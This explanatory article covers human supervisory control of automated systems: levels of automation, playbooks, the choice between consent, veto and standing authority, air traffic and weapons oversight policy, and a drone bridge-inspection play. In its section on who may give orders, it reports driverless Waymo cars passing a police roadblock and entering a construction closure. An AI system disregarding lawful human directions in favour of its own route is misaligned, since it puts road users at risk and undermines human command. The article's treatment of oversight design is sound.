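# Human command of automated systems: stored procedures, operator awareness and override

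## What it means to command automation instead of operating it

In human command of automated systems, a person gives a machine high-level orders, the machine's software works out and performs the steps, and the person can still change or stop what happens. People run autopilots, chemical plants, air-defence batteries and uncrewed vehicles this way, and more recently AI agents that act on computers. In many of these systems, engineers write and approve the procedures beforehand, so the person gives an order by picking a procedure and filling in a few details.

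In a test flight over California in early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat US fighter, directed Anduril's uncrewed jet, the YFQ-44A Fury. The Fury belongs to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which pairs drones with crewed fighters. The Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives" to the drone (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

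Writing for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, relays Anduril's account that the pilot sent updated mission plans over a tactical data link and directed the drone through tactical manoeuvres. Łysoń (2026), in *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem*, reports for the Polish technology site CHIP that the drone's software interpreted each command and then handled the flight path, speed, altitude, manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot had no second control stick and did not choose the drone's bank angle.

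Neither account lists individual orders, but The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) gives examples from an earlier test. An F-22 pilot told a different drone to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol (guarding an area against enemy aircraft) and simulate engaging a threat. The pilot could have given any of these instructions to another pilot.

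Fighter pilots command drones instead of flying them by hand because they already have an aircraft to fly, sensors to manage, threats to assess and weapons decisions to make. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* calls flying a drone by hand on top of that "next to impossible". The October flight does not show how well a pilot can supervise a drone. It involved only one, and Łysoń notes that the Air Force did not disclose the communication delay, the number of times the pilot intervened, or how the pilot's workload grows as drones are added. The programme has nevertheless moved on, and in November *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported the first flight of several such drones in formation.

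### Supervisory control

Engineers call what the F-22 pilot was doing supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine and watching the results while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Sheridan and Hennessy's National Research Council workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defines it as a person's starting, monitoring and adjusting of processes that otherwise run automatically. The operator is the person who gives the orders and answers for what the system does while it runs. An operator holds command authority, the recognised right to order, approve, change or stop an action.

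Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer most closely associated with supervisory control, gives the operator five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Teaching means telling the machine what to do, whether by programming it, showing it or calling up something already stored in it. Some versions of the list add diagnosing what has gone wrong as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. The unsigned overview *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* summarises Sheridan's 2021 account, in which supervisory control is now the dominant way people and automation work together.

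An experimental robot arm at MIT in the late 1970s illustrates the roles. To have the arm take nuts off bolts, the operator plans the sequence and then teaches it. The operator guides the arm onto a nut, presses a button to record the position, sets the strength of the grip, records a half turn, and adds a pull. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on its thread, so the arm lets go, turns back and repeats. The operator saves the procedure, including this test, as NUT-OFF and can run it on any nut, at any angle.

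The operator monitors the arm while it works. The operator can take over immediately by pulling on the control stick, or press STOP to freeze the arm until they signal it to continue or end the run. If a trial run goes badly, the operator edits the faulty lines and saves a better version, which is the most basic form of the learning role.

### Levels and functions of automation

The undersea work of that period also produced the best-known scale in the field. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do varied underwater jobs alone. Designers needed a way to talk about the ground in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. In the form that later became standard, the computer does the following at each level:

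1. offers no help, so that the person decides and does everything;
2. offers a full set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to object, then acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only on request;
9. acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it;
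10. decides and acts alone, without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal, though it looks small. If the operator is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6.

A single scale is too coarse, though, because most systems automate some parts of a job far more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A car's navigation system gathers traffic data and computes travel times without the driver's help, proposes a route that the driver may ignore, and leaves the steering to the driver. Ordinary cruise control automates only the implementation. The driver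 watches the road and picks the speed, and the system holds it. Rating either system with one number out of ten would hide which functions it automates, which is what a designer most needs to know.

Researchers disagree about how well such models predict what operators will do. In a reply to comments by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accept his point that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what researchers see in practice. They want the field to turn from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. The levels and functions are still a good vocabulary for describing a design, but they are much less reliable for predicting how well it will work.

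### The playbook

A level of automation describes how work is divided between operator and machine, but it does not give the operator a way to tell the machine what to do. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman borrowed a solution from sport, in work that goes back to Miller's 1999 proposals for tasking uncrewed combat aircraft. A sports team rehearses a set of named plays instead of planning each move from scratch on the field, and one word from the right player starts a complicated piece of teamwork.

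Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the "Hail Mary" from American football as an example. In this play, many players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. Calling this play sets a goal and a rough method but leaves open how many players run, which paths they take, and who catches the ball. It rules out a running play, even though one might gain just as much ground. A quarterback who calls the play and adds nothing is in effect telling the team to do whatever they think best within those limits. The quarterback can also give more specific instructions, such as telling four players exactly where to run.

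For machines, a play is a stored procedure that an operator can call by name and adjust before the machine carries it out. A playbook is the set of plays approved for a given system and use. In the earlier test, the F-22 pilot ordered the MQ-20 drone to "fly a combat air patrol". Like a Hail Mary, this play has a short name and a familiar pattern, and the pilot can specify the details or leave them open.

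Delegation is appealing largely because it lets the operator choose how much effort to spend. Calling a play takes a moment. Adding instructions takes longer, and reviewing the machine's plan takes longer still, but the operator then better understands what is about to happen. Miller also thinks delegation improves accountability, because a delegated order is a kind of contract. The subordinate avoids blame by staying within the limits the order sets, and the supervisor can judge the result against definite terms.

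Miller acknowledges that machines lack much of the shared understanding that keeps orders between people short. A team captain who calls for a pass does not have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, even if that would help the pass succeed. Miller calls this shared layer of rules and priorities the "backplane". Machines have only the parts of it that engineers have built in, such as an oil refinery's fail-safe routines or a drone's low-fuel alert. If the operator relies on a rule or priority that the machine lacks, the machine can carry out the play correctly and still do something no human subordinate would have done. But an operator who spelled out every contingency would be programming the machine, and would save no work.

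### Adaptable and adaptive automation

An operator who calls a play, tunes it or takes a task back is using adaptable automation, in which the person decides how much the machine does at any moment. In adaptive automation, the system adjusts this itself. A cockpit might take over radio tuning when its sensors indicate that the pilot is overloaded, and hand the task back later. Such a system needs some measure of the person's condition. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews the history of adaptive automation and methods for classifying the operator's "functional state".

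People often confuse the level of automation with related ideas such as supervisory control and allocation authority. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, Sheridan (2011) set out to sharpen these distinctions. Allocation authority, the power to decide who does which task, is the useful concept here because two systems can have the same level of automation at a given moment but differ completely in who may change it.

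Adaptable automation gives operators the extra job of deciding what to delegate, and they may be least able to do it when they most need help. Adaptive automation removes that job but can change the division of work without an order, so operators also have to keep track of those changes. Playbooks are a form of adaptable automation that makes delegating easier by keeping the order short.

### The terms of authority

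Each action also needs a rule about permission, no matter who decides how the work is divided. The terms in this table recur in every field where people command machines.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The machine acts only after a person approves | A drone holds its missile until the pilot authorises the shot |
| Veto | The machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time | An office computer restarts in ten minutes unless the user clicks "postpone" |
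| Standing authority | A person permits a class of actions in advance, with no approval or veto for each one | A plant's control system may move a valve anywhere between two limits |
| Override | The operator disregards, redirects, reverses, takes over or stops an automated action | A driver brakes, and the cruise control disengages |
| Safe state | The system can hold this condition after an interruption without causing harm | A drone that loses its control signal flies to a set point and circles there |

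Consent corresponds to level 5 on the ten-point scale and veto to level 6. A machine usually combines several of these rules. The Fury in effect had standing authority over its own speed and altitude, but Łysoń points out that any real use of its weapons would still need human authorisation. The procedure sets aside a period for a veto before the machine acts, but an operator may need to override the machine at any point, including after the damage has begun.

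Safe states can be hard to find. A lathe can be stopped, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a drone can circle safely only while its fuel lasts.

### The difficulty at the centre

All these arrangements rely on a person who can step in, and automation tends to make that person less ready to do so. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* summarises several causes identified by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. People notice changes they make themselves better than changes another agent makes, so their situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will come next) declines. They stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, and miss its rare errors. Their manual skills fade with disuse, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already counted among the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

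The causes reinforce one another, and better automation does not remove them. An operator whose machine fails every hour stays alert and in practice, but one whose machine fails once a year has to take over after months without handling the task, probably in a situation too difficult for the software.

The F-22 pilot can intervene only by sending the Fury a better order, because the cockpit has no controls for flying the drone. To do that, the pilot has to work out what the drone is doing, and why, while flying another aircraft. If the data link fails, Łysoń expects that the drone would keep flying safely and carry out some of its earlier instructions, but it would receive no new target data or further commands.

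## Deciding which actions need an order, an approval or a chance to veto

The Fury adjusts its own speed without approval, but a person would have to authorise a shot. Designers face the same kind of choice for everything else a machine can do, and they do best to decide one action at a time, because a job such as "manage the suppliers" includes some steps that don't need checking and others that nobody would leave to a machine.

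### Sorting the actions

The designer begins by listing every action the machine can take, whether or not the job calls for it. An AI agent that answers a company's email can usually delete the email too, so both go on the list. Removing an ability the job doesn't need, which security engineers call least privilege, is safer than writing a rule about when to use it. Least privilege is the first of ten principles for managing AI agents that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out alongside *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

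For each action that remains, the designer looks at reversibility, severity, the time available and how well someone can specify the action in advance.

An action that someone can easily undo, such as drafting an email, rarely needs permission. Nobody can take back an email once a customer has read it. Even a reversible action becomes permanent if nobody notices the mistake in time, so it helps to ask who would notice and when.

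Severity means the worst plausible result, which can be much worse than the usual one. For example, most payments to new suppliers go through without trouble, but the firm could lose the whole payment if an invoice is forged.

The time available starts when the machine can propose the action and ends when the action would no longer help. Within that time, a person has to notice the request, understand it and answer. If a reactor will overheat in ten seconds and its operators take a minute to answer, it will overheat before they can approve an action to prevent it.

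An action is easy to specify in advance if someone can write down when it is right, in terms the machine can check, as in "Reorder paper when fewer than five boxes remain." An instruction to drop suppliers who have become unreliable doesn't meet this condition, because people disagree about what counts as unreliable and would want to hear the supplier's side. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, makes a similar distinction for weapons. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that weapons that choose their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where little would confuse the sensors. But he thinks machines lack the judgement to tell whether a child crouching by the road in a war-torn street is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

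The answers usually settle the arrangement. Standing authority suits an action that someone can specify closely and undo cheaply. A veto suits one that is mostly routine but occasionally wrong for reasons a person would spot, as long as somebody is likely to be watching and a missed veto does limited damage. Consent suits severe or irreversible actions when there is time to ask. Under a direct order, the machine does nothing until a person thinks of the action and asks for it, which suits decisions about what the goal should be. Here is how the sort might come out for a hypothetical AI agent that does a small firm's purchasing:

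| Action | Can someone undo it? | Worst plausible result | Time to decide | Can someone specify it in advance? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | Nothing to undo | Wasted minutes | Any | Yes | Standing authority |
| Reorder usual stock under a price cap | Yes, by returning it | Surplus stock | Days | Yes | Standing authority |
| Move a late delivery to another carrier | Partly | A second delivery fee | An hour | Mostly | Veto |
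| Pay a new supplier | Rarely | Loss of the full sum to fraud | A day | No | Consent |
| End a supplier's contract | No | Loss of a key supplier | Weeks | No | Direct order |

Actions with severe consequences that leave no time to consult a person are the hardest to classify. The designer can narrow the conditions for such an action until it is acceptable to give the machine standing authority to take it, as engineers do with a reactor's emergency shutdown, or can remove the machine's ability to take it. If the designer instead added a three-second veto that was too short to use, the operator would be answerable for a decision they had no part in.

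### Putting numbers on the choice

A rough calculation helps when the choice is close. Suppose that 0.2% of a machine's proposed actions are harmful and that each harmful action does 10,000 units of damage. Under standing authority, every harmful action goes ahead, so the average damage is 0.002 × 10,000 = 20 units per action.

Under consent, the delay from each approval counts as a loss of 5. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions, the remaining fifth of the expected harm is 4, which brings the total loss to 9. If the same reviewers have a veto instead and act in time only half the time, they stop 40% of the harm, and the remaining 60% is a loss of 12.

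Consent has the lowest expected loss here only because the reviewers are good at catching harmful actions. If they catch a share q of them, the expected loss per action is 5 from delay plus 20(1 − q) from harm. Under standing authority it is 20, so consent is better only if q exceeds 25%. In general, the break-even catch rate is the loss from delay per approval divided by the expected harm per action without approval.

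The veto works better as reviewers get quicker. With an 80% catch rate, it becomes better than consent once they act in time in more than about 69% of cases. This comparison slightly favors the veto because it leaves out the attention required of the person who has to keep watching.

Reviewers also reject harmless actions. Suppose that blocking a harmless action loses work worth 100. The loss from these mistakes is half as large under a veto as under consent, because half of the reviewers' rejections come too late to stop the action.

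| Share of harmless actions that reviewers would reject | Standing authority | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| 2% | 20 | 11 | 13 |
| 10% | 20 | 19 | 17 |

At 10%, the veto has the lowest average loss, and consent would do better than standing authority only if reviewers caught at least about 75% of harmful actions. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every harmful action, but the average loss would be about 105 per action. Measures of reviewer performance therefore have to count both harmful actions approved and harmless actions rejected.

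The 80% is an assumption. Real catch rates depend on the task, how many requests people have to answer, and what the reviewer can see. In August 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated to Ramos that the enemy was in the same place, and he authorised his men to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people must keep the lethal decision. But his experience also shows how an approval can fail, since he had no information that contradicted the request. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome.

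Sorting the actions first can reduce the total of delay and missed harm more than improving the reviewers can. Suppose all the harmful actions fall within one tenth of the cases, and the designer can identify that tenth beforehand. If only those cases need approval, the average delay per action falls from 5 to 0.5. The harm that reviewers miss still averages 4, so the total falls from 9 to 4.5. Reviewers also have a tenth as many requests to read, which should help them stay attentive.

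### Relaxing an approval

Approvals stop being worth their cost once a machine is reliable enough. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions and save an average of 8,000 per harmful proposal, an approval that costs 5 is worthwhile only if more than 1 proposal in 1,600 is harmful. A designer can start by requiring consent and move to standing authority when there is good evidence that the share of harmful proposals has fallen below that level.

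Statisticians' "rule of three" shows roughly how much evidence this takes. If the last n proposals were all harmless, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/n. Getting below 1 in 1,600 therefore takes 4,800 harmless proposals in a row. If each harm cost 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, the threshold would be 1 in 160,000 and it would take 480,000. A good record can justify relaxing approvals for frequent, mild actions, but hardly any organisation could build a long enough record for rare actions that could be disastrous.

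The record has to include the harmful proposals that reviewers caught, or the machine will get credit for the reviewers' work. It also loses much of its value after a software update or a move to a new setting, because the earlier proposals came from a different version of the machine or a different task. One agent's clean record is weak evidence about how several agents will behave together. Bengio and colleagues include validated deployment and human oversight in their ten principles, but note that the evidence behind the ten varies considerably and that practice around multi-agent systems is still a subject of research.

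### Authority contracts in air traffic control

The right arrangement can also change from one hour to the next. CODA, a European research project, is designing a digital assistant for air traffic controllers that takes on more of their routine work when they are busy. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its three modes, each of which comes with what they call an authority contract:

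- In Manual mode, the controller does every task while the assistant monitors and informs.
- In Proactive-Light mode, the assistant offers to take over a task and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong mode, the assistant takes over the task, notifies the controller immediately and leaves a short period for a veto.

The designers chose three modes because controllers might mix up a larger number, and having only manual and automatic modes would not distinguish suggesting an action from taking it.

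The contracts cover only tasks that meet five conditions. The task must not create or change a clearance that keeps aircraft safely apart, and it must have no immediate effect on the distance between aircraft. It must be limited in time and consequence. The controller must be able to see, interrupt and reverse it. Finally, neither the traffic nor the coordination between controllers at that moment may make the delegation ambiguous.

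These conditions depend on the situation as well as the type of task. The assistant may suggest a speed change to smooth the flow of traffic, but when the purpose is to keep two aircraft apart, the same change is left to the controller alone. Classifying actions only by name, with every speed change in one category, would miss this difference.

To choose the mode, the software rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), now and in the near future. It then takes a weighted average of the present and predicted ratings for each. With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and predicted to be high scores 2.5. The highest of the three scores decides the mode, but it must stay past a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes. The thresholds for stepping up and stepping down differ, which keeps the assistant from switching rapidly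 back and forth. The assistant can enter Proactive-Strong only with a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state, which comes from physiological and behavioural signals.

This design replaces approval with a veto when controllers are busiest and so, presumably, least likely to veto in time. The five conditions make that tolerable. If the earlier calculation put the harm from a bad action at 100 instead of 10,000, the expected loss per action would be 0.2 under standing authority and about 5 under consent, so a missed veto would matter far less than the time spent on approvals. The argument holds only if the software can recognise the tasks that fail the conditions. Veyrié and colleagues developed the design through workshops with expert controllers and do not claim to have shown that it lets controllers handle more traffic.

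### Who may give the order

An authority contract also has to name the person who holds authority over each action. Only one person should hold it at a time, and the system should display who it is. If "the team" holds a veto, each member can assume that somebody else is watching. Different people can have authority over different actions. In the purchasing example, a buyer might approve payments up to a limit and the owner might approve anything larger.

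When a shift ends, authority has to pass from one person to another. Pilots do this aloud: one says "you have control", the other answers "I have control", and neither assumes that the handover has happened until both have spoken. With an automated system, a request for approval may be waiting, or the time for a veto may be running out, while the two people are talking. A cautious design pauses veto periods during a handover and has the incoming operator confirm any approval that the machine has not yet acted on. CODA's design is similarly cautious about handovers between sectors of airspace. Its assistant may remind a controller that a handover is due or prepare it, but not if the two sectors are still negotiating or the transfer conditions are unusual.

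Two people with authority may also give conflicting orders, as when a fighter pilot sends a drone north while a commander on the ground calls it home. Obeying the latest order is simple, but a delayed data link can deliver orders in the wrong sequence. Obeying the more senior person fails when the junior one has the better view. One workable rule lets anyone with authority halt an action but lets only the named holder start or resume it. For an aircraft, "halt" has to mean entering a safe state, such as circling, that the designer has chosen in advance.

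A machine must sometimes obey people outside the organisation that runs it. A police officer, for example, can direct a driverless car as they would a human driver. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco when a driverless Waymo car tried to get past them. The day before, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring the company's driverless cars from all California freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

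Police who block a road with a patrol car are giving an order, and a road crew that closes a lane is in effect doing the same. The footage from Highway 280 does not show whether the Waymo car failed to recognise the order or recognised it and still gave priority to its route. A failure to recognise the order calls for better perception, while putting the route first calls for a rule that ranks police directions above the trip. The car also has no way to authenticate the order. If it obeys anyone who looks like an officer, pranksters can stop it, but on a city street a needless stop will usually do less harm than ignoring a real officer. On a freeway, where stopping in a lane is dangerous, the car has to slow down with the surrounding traffic or pull over.

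California's order withdrew Waymo's standing authority to drive on the state's freeways but let its cars keep using ordinary streets. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the restrictions to 11 November and reports that they apply to both the company's driverless-testing permit and its deployment permit. They last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, which it must do without driverless tests on the state's freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company also stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

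### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in fields such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 14 covers how companies design these systems, and Article 26 covers how organisations use them.

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mostly leaves open the choice between consent, veto and standing authority, but calls for oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under any of these arrangements, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the system recommends. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state.

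The article does require consent for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a person serious harm.

Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the job. Giving the task to a junior employee with no power to stop the system would not satisfy this requirement. The organisation must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk.

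Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The Commission's text marks no amendments to Article 14, so its requirements stay the same.

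### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities.

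Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Pentagon's three levels of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which is close to a direct order or consent. An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets itself while a person watches and can intervene. This resembles a veto, but the operator has only as much time to intervene as the engagement allows. An autonomous weapon needs no further human action once someone has activated it, so it has standing authority.

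The same drone can operate at different levels of autonomy, depending partly on the rules the military adopts. Anduril markets its Altius drone as operator-supervised, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to strike. A change of policy could alter the level of autonomy without any change to the drone.

"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. In a 2016 statement, the US mission to the United Nations described the term as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason not to require approval for every shot, since a defence against incoming missiles may leave no time to get it. But the vagueness makes the standard hard to enforce, because an official who wants to loosen control can always argue that less judgement is appropriate.

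Even the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves gaps. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one. One way to close the gap would be for every approval to specify a time, a place and a description of the target, and to lapse when any of these no longer holds.

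A presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

Congress may also write the standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add requirements that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its action, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets. The bill would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

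## Writing a stored procedure that a machine can execute on command

A designer who has sorted a machine's actions into consent, veto and standing authority still has to build those decisions into the machine, which in a playbook system means writing them into the plays. Engineers and experienced operators write each play long before anyone calls it, so they have to anticipate, for example, what a drone should do over a flooded river with a third of its battery left.

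### The parts of a play

Suppose a county wants to inspect a bridge during a flood before it lets traffic back on. One operator works from a van on the bank, with three camera drones and an assistant who changes batteries. A play for this job, hypothetically named INSPECT BRIDGE, needs nine parts:

| Part | What it settles | INSPECT BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the operator wants | Usable photographs of all nine sections of the bridge |
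| Conditions for starting | What must be true before the machine acts | Wind under 10 metres per second, full batteries, permission to use the airspace |
| Adjustable parameters | What the operator can fill in | Which bridge, which sections need close photographs, and in what order |
| Limits | What the machine may never do, whatever the call | Come within 3 metres of the bridge or the water, fly under the deck, or fly over people |
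| Resources | What the machine may use | Three drones, a spare battery for each, and the airspace around the bridge up to 80 metres |
| Steps | The work and its order | Fly out, photograph each section, check the pictures for blur, fly home |
| Points that return to the operator | When the machine must ask | Someone walks onto the bridge, a section will go unphotographed, or a drone needs a second flight |
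| Conditions for ending | When the play is over | All nine sections done, 30 minutes gone, or an order to stop |
| Failure and lost contact | What each drone does when something goes wrong | Low battery: leave while there is enough to get home with 20% to spare. Lost link: back away from the bridge, hover for 30 seconds, climb to 60 metres and fly home, returning to work only on the operator's order |

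An operator can change a parameter with each call, but a limit holds for every call. If the 3-metre distance were a parameter, an operator who wanted sharper pictures could set it to one metre.

The permissions sorted earlier apply at the points where the procedure returns to the operator, and they can differ from step to step. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives the example of a play named Overfly, in which a drone photographs a target. The software might need approval for its choice of aircraft and for takeoff, be free to decide how to fly to the target, and only recommend how to take the picture. Miller treats authority over resources separately. An assistant who can spend $5,000 on a trip without asking has more freedom than one who must ask above $100, even if both have the same job.

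A machine's safety can depend on the conditions for ending its procedure. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a flying weapon for finding mobile missile launchers. It could travel 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, recounts that it did well in tests but never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought it too likely to hit the wrong target, especially in a wider or longer search. Pentagon policy calls for such a weapon to finish within the time its commander intended, or else to stop or ask a person before continuing. This weapon had no data link for asking, and adding one would have raised its cost and created new vulnerabilities.

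### From a call to a plan

Software can fill in what an operator leaves out only if both use the same terms for the job. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) presents a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The prototype is built around a hierarchy of tasks that the operator and the software share. The task Ground Attack, for instance, always includes flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing air defences with artillery, a decoy or an additional attack. Each task is a template with blanks to fill in, such as the location of the objective.

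An operator who calls the prototype's Airfield Denial play must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually by clicking on a map. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" to have the planning software fill in the rest, or keep choosing subtasks, aircraft and waypoints. Miller writes in *Delegation Architectures* that as few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

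The planner works down the hierarchy. For each task that the operator has left open, it picks subtasks that could accomplish it, assigns aircraft and other resources, and checks the result against fuel, deadlines and the operator's instructions. It can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. It either returns a plan that obeys every instruction or reports why none exists, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board. Reporting failure is essential because if the planner relaxed an instruction without saying so, the operator would approve the plan without knowing what had changed.

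The planner stops adding detail once it reaches tasks that other software on the aircraft can handle, and that software makes the small adjustments in flight. A plan could in principle specify a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 13:42, but Miller and colleagues point out that events would make that useless long before takeoff.

Planning is harder once the aircraft are in the air. If an operator calls Airfield Denial for a drone that is already circling nearby, the software has to detect that the play no longer needs a takeoff. Miller considered this one of the open challenges. He had only a proof of concept then, and rigorous experiments with operators came later.

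The US Air Force's IMPACT control station, a prototype for defending a base with air, ground and sea vehicles, divides the work among several programs. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes how they respond when the operator calls for air surveillance of a building. One program recommends a vehicle by comparing factors such as travel time and fuel use. Another calculates a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third monitors progress and alerts the operator if the vehicle will be late. In a study with 24 participants, people wanted to see more easily which plays (stored procedures) belonged to which task, so the redesigned display gives a task and its plays the same colour.

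### One call to INSPECT BRIDGE

Each of the county's drones uses 4% of its battery a minute and takes two minutes to reach the bridge. It arrives with 92% and has to leave with 28%, which covers 8% for the flight home and the 20% reserve. That allows 16 minutes of photography. Photographing a section takes four minutes at the normal distance and six minutes close up.

The operator calls the play, names the bridge and asks for close photographs of everything. The planner assigns three sections to each drone and calculates that each drone would need 18 minutes. It reports that the job can't be done with one flight per drone, and offers either fewer close photographs or second flights. The operator chooses close photographs of only the three main piers, with one pier per drone. Each drone now needs 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 minutes, and the operator accepts the plan.

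Drone B's sections are over the middle of the river, where gusts raise its battery use to 5% a minute. After two sections, it has 42% left. A third would leave it with 22%, but in this wind it needs 30% to get home with its reserve intact. The other drones can't take over the four-minute section because they have only two minutes to spare. Under the play, the software can't drop the section without the operator's approval, so it proposes a second flight. The operator agrees, the assistant changes the battery, and drone B flies its last section. It lands 25 minutes after the first takeoff.

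Meanwhile, drone C has lost its link behind a steel tower, a minute into its second section. It backs away, hovers for 30 seconds and climbs. The operator can't see where it is, but knows the sequence and can keep the other drones out of its way. At 60 metres the link comes back. The drone keeps heading home until the operator sends it back to work, because the operator might have reassigned its sections by then. The detour takes 90 seconds and uses 6% of the battery. Drone C finishes its last section with 30%, two points more than it needs to leave.

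Climbing after a lost link is safe here only because INSPECT BRIDGE forbids flying under the deck, where a climbing drone would hit the bridge. An author who copies a lost-link response from one play to another has to check that it suits where the new play will be flown.

### Five ways to delegate

INSPECT BRIDGE mixes several kinds of instruction. Miller distinguishes five, each of which puts a different duty on the machine:

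| Method | Example at the bridge | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Find out whether any pier has cracked" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Full or partial plan | "Photograph piers 1, 2 and 3 in that order" | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | "Stay away from the downstream side" | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
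| Requirement | "Include a close photograph of the middle pier" | Include it, or report that it can't |
| Priority | "The piers matter more than the deck" | Get the best result by that ranking |

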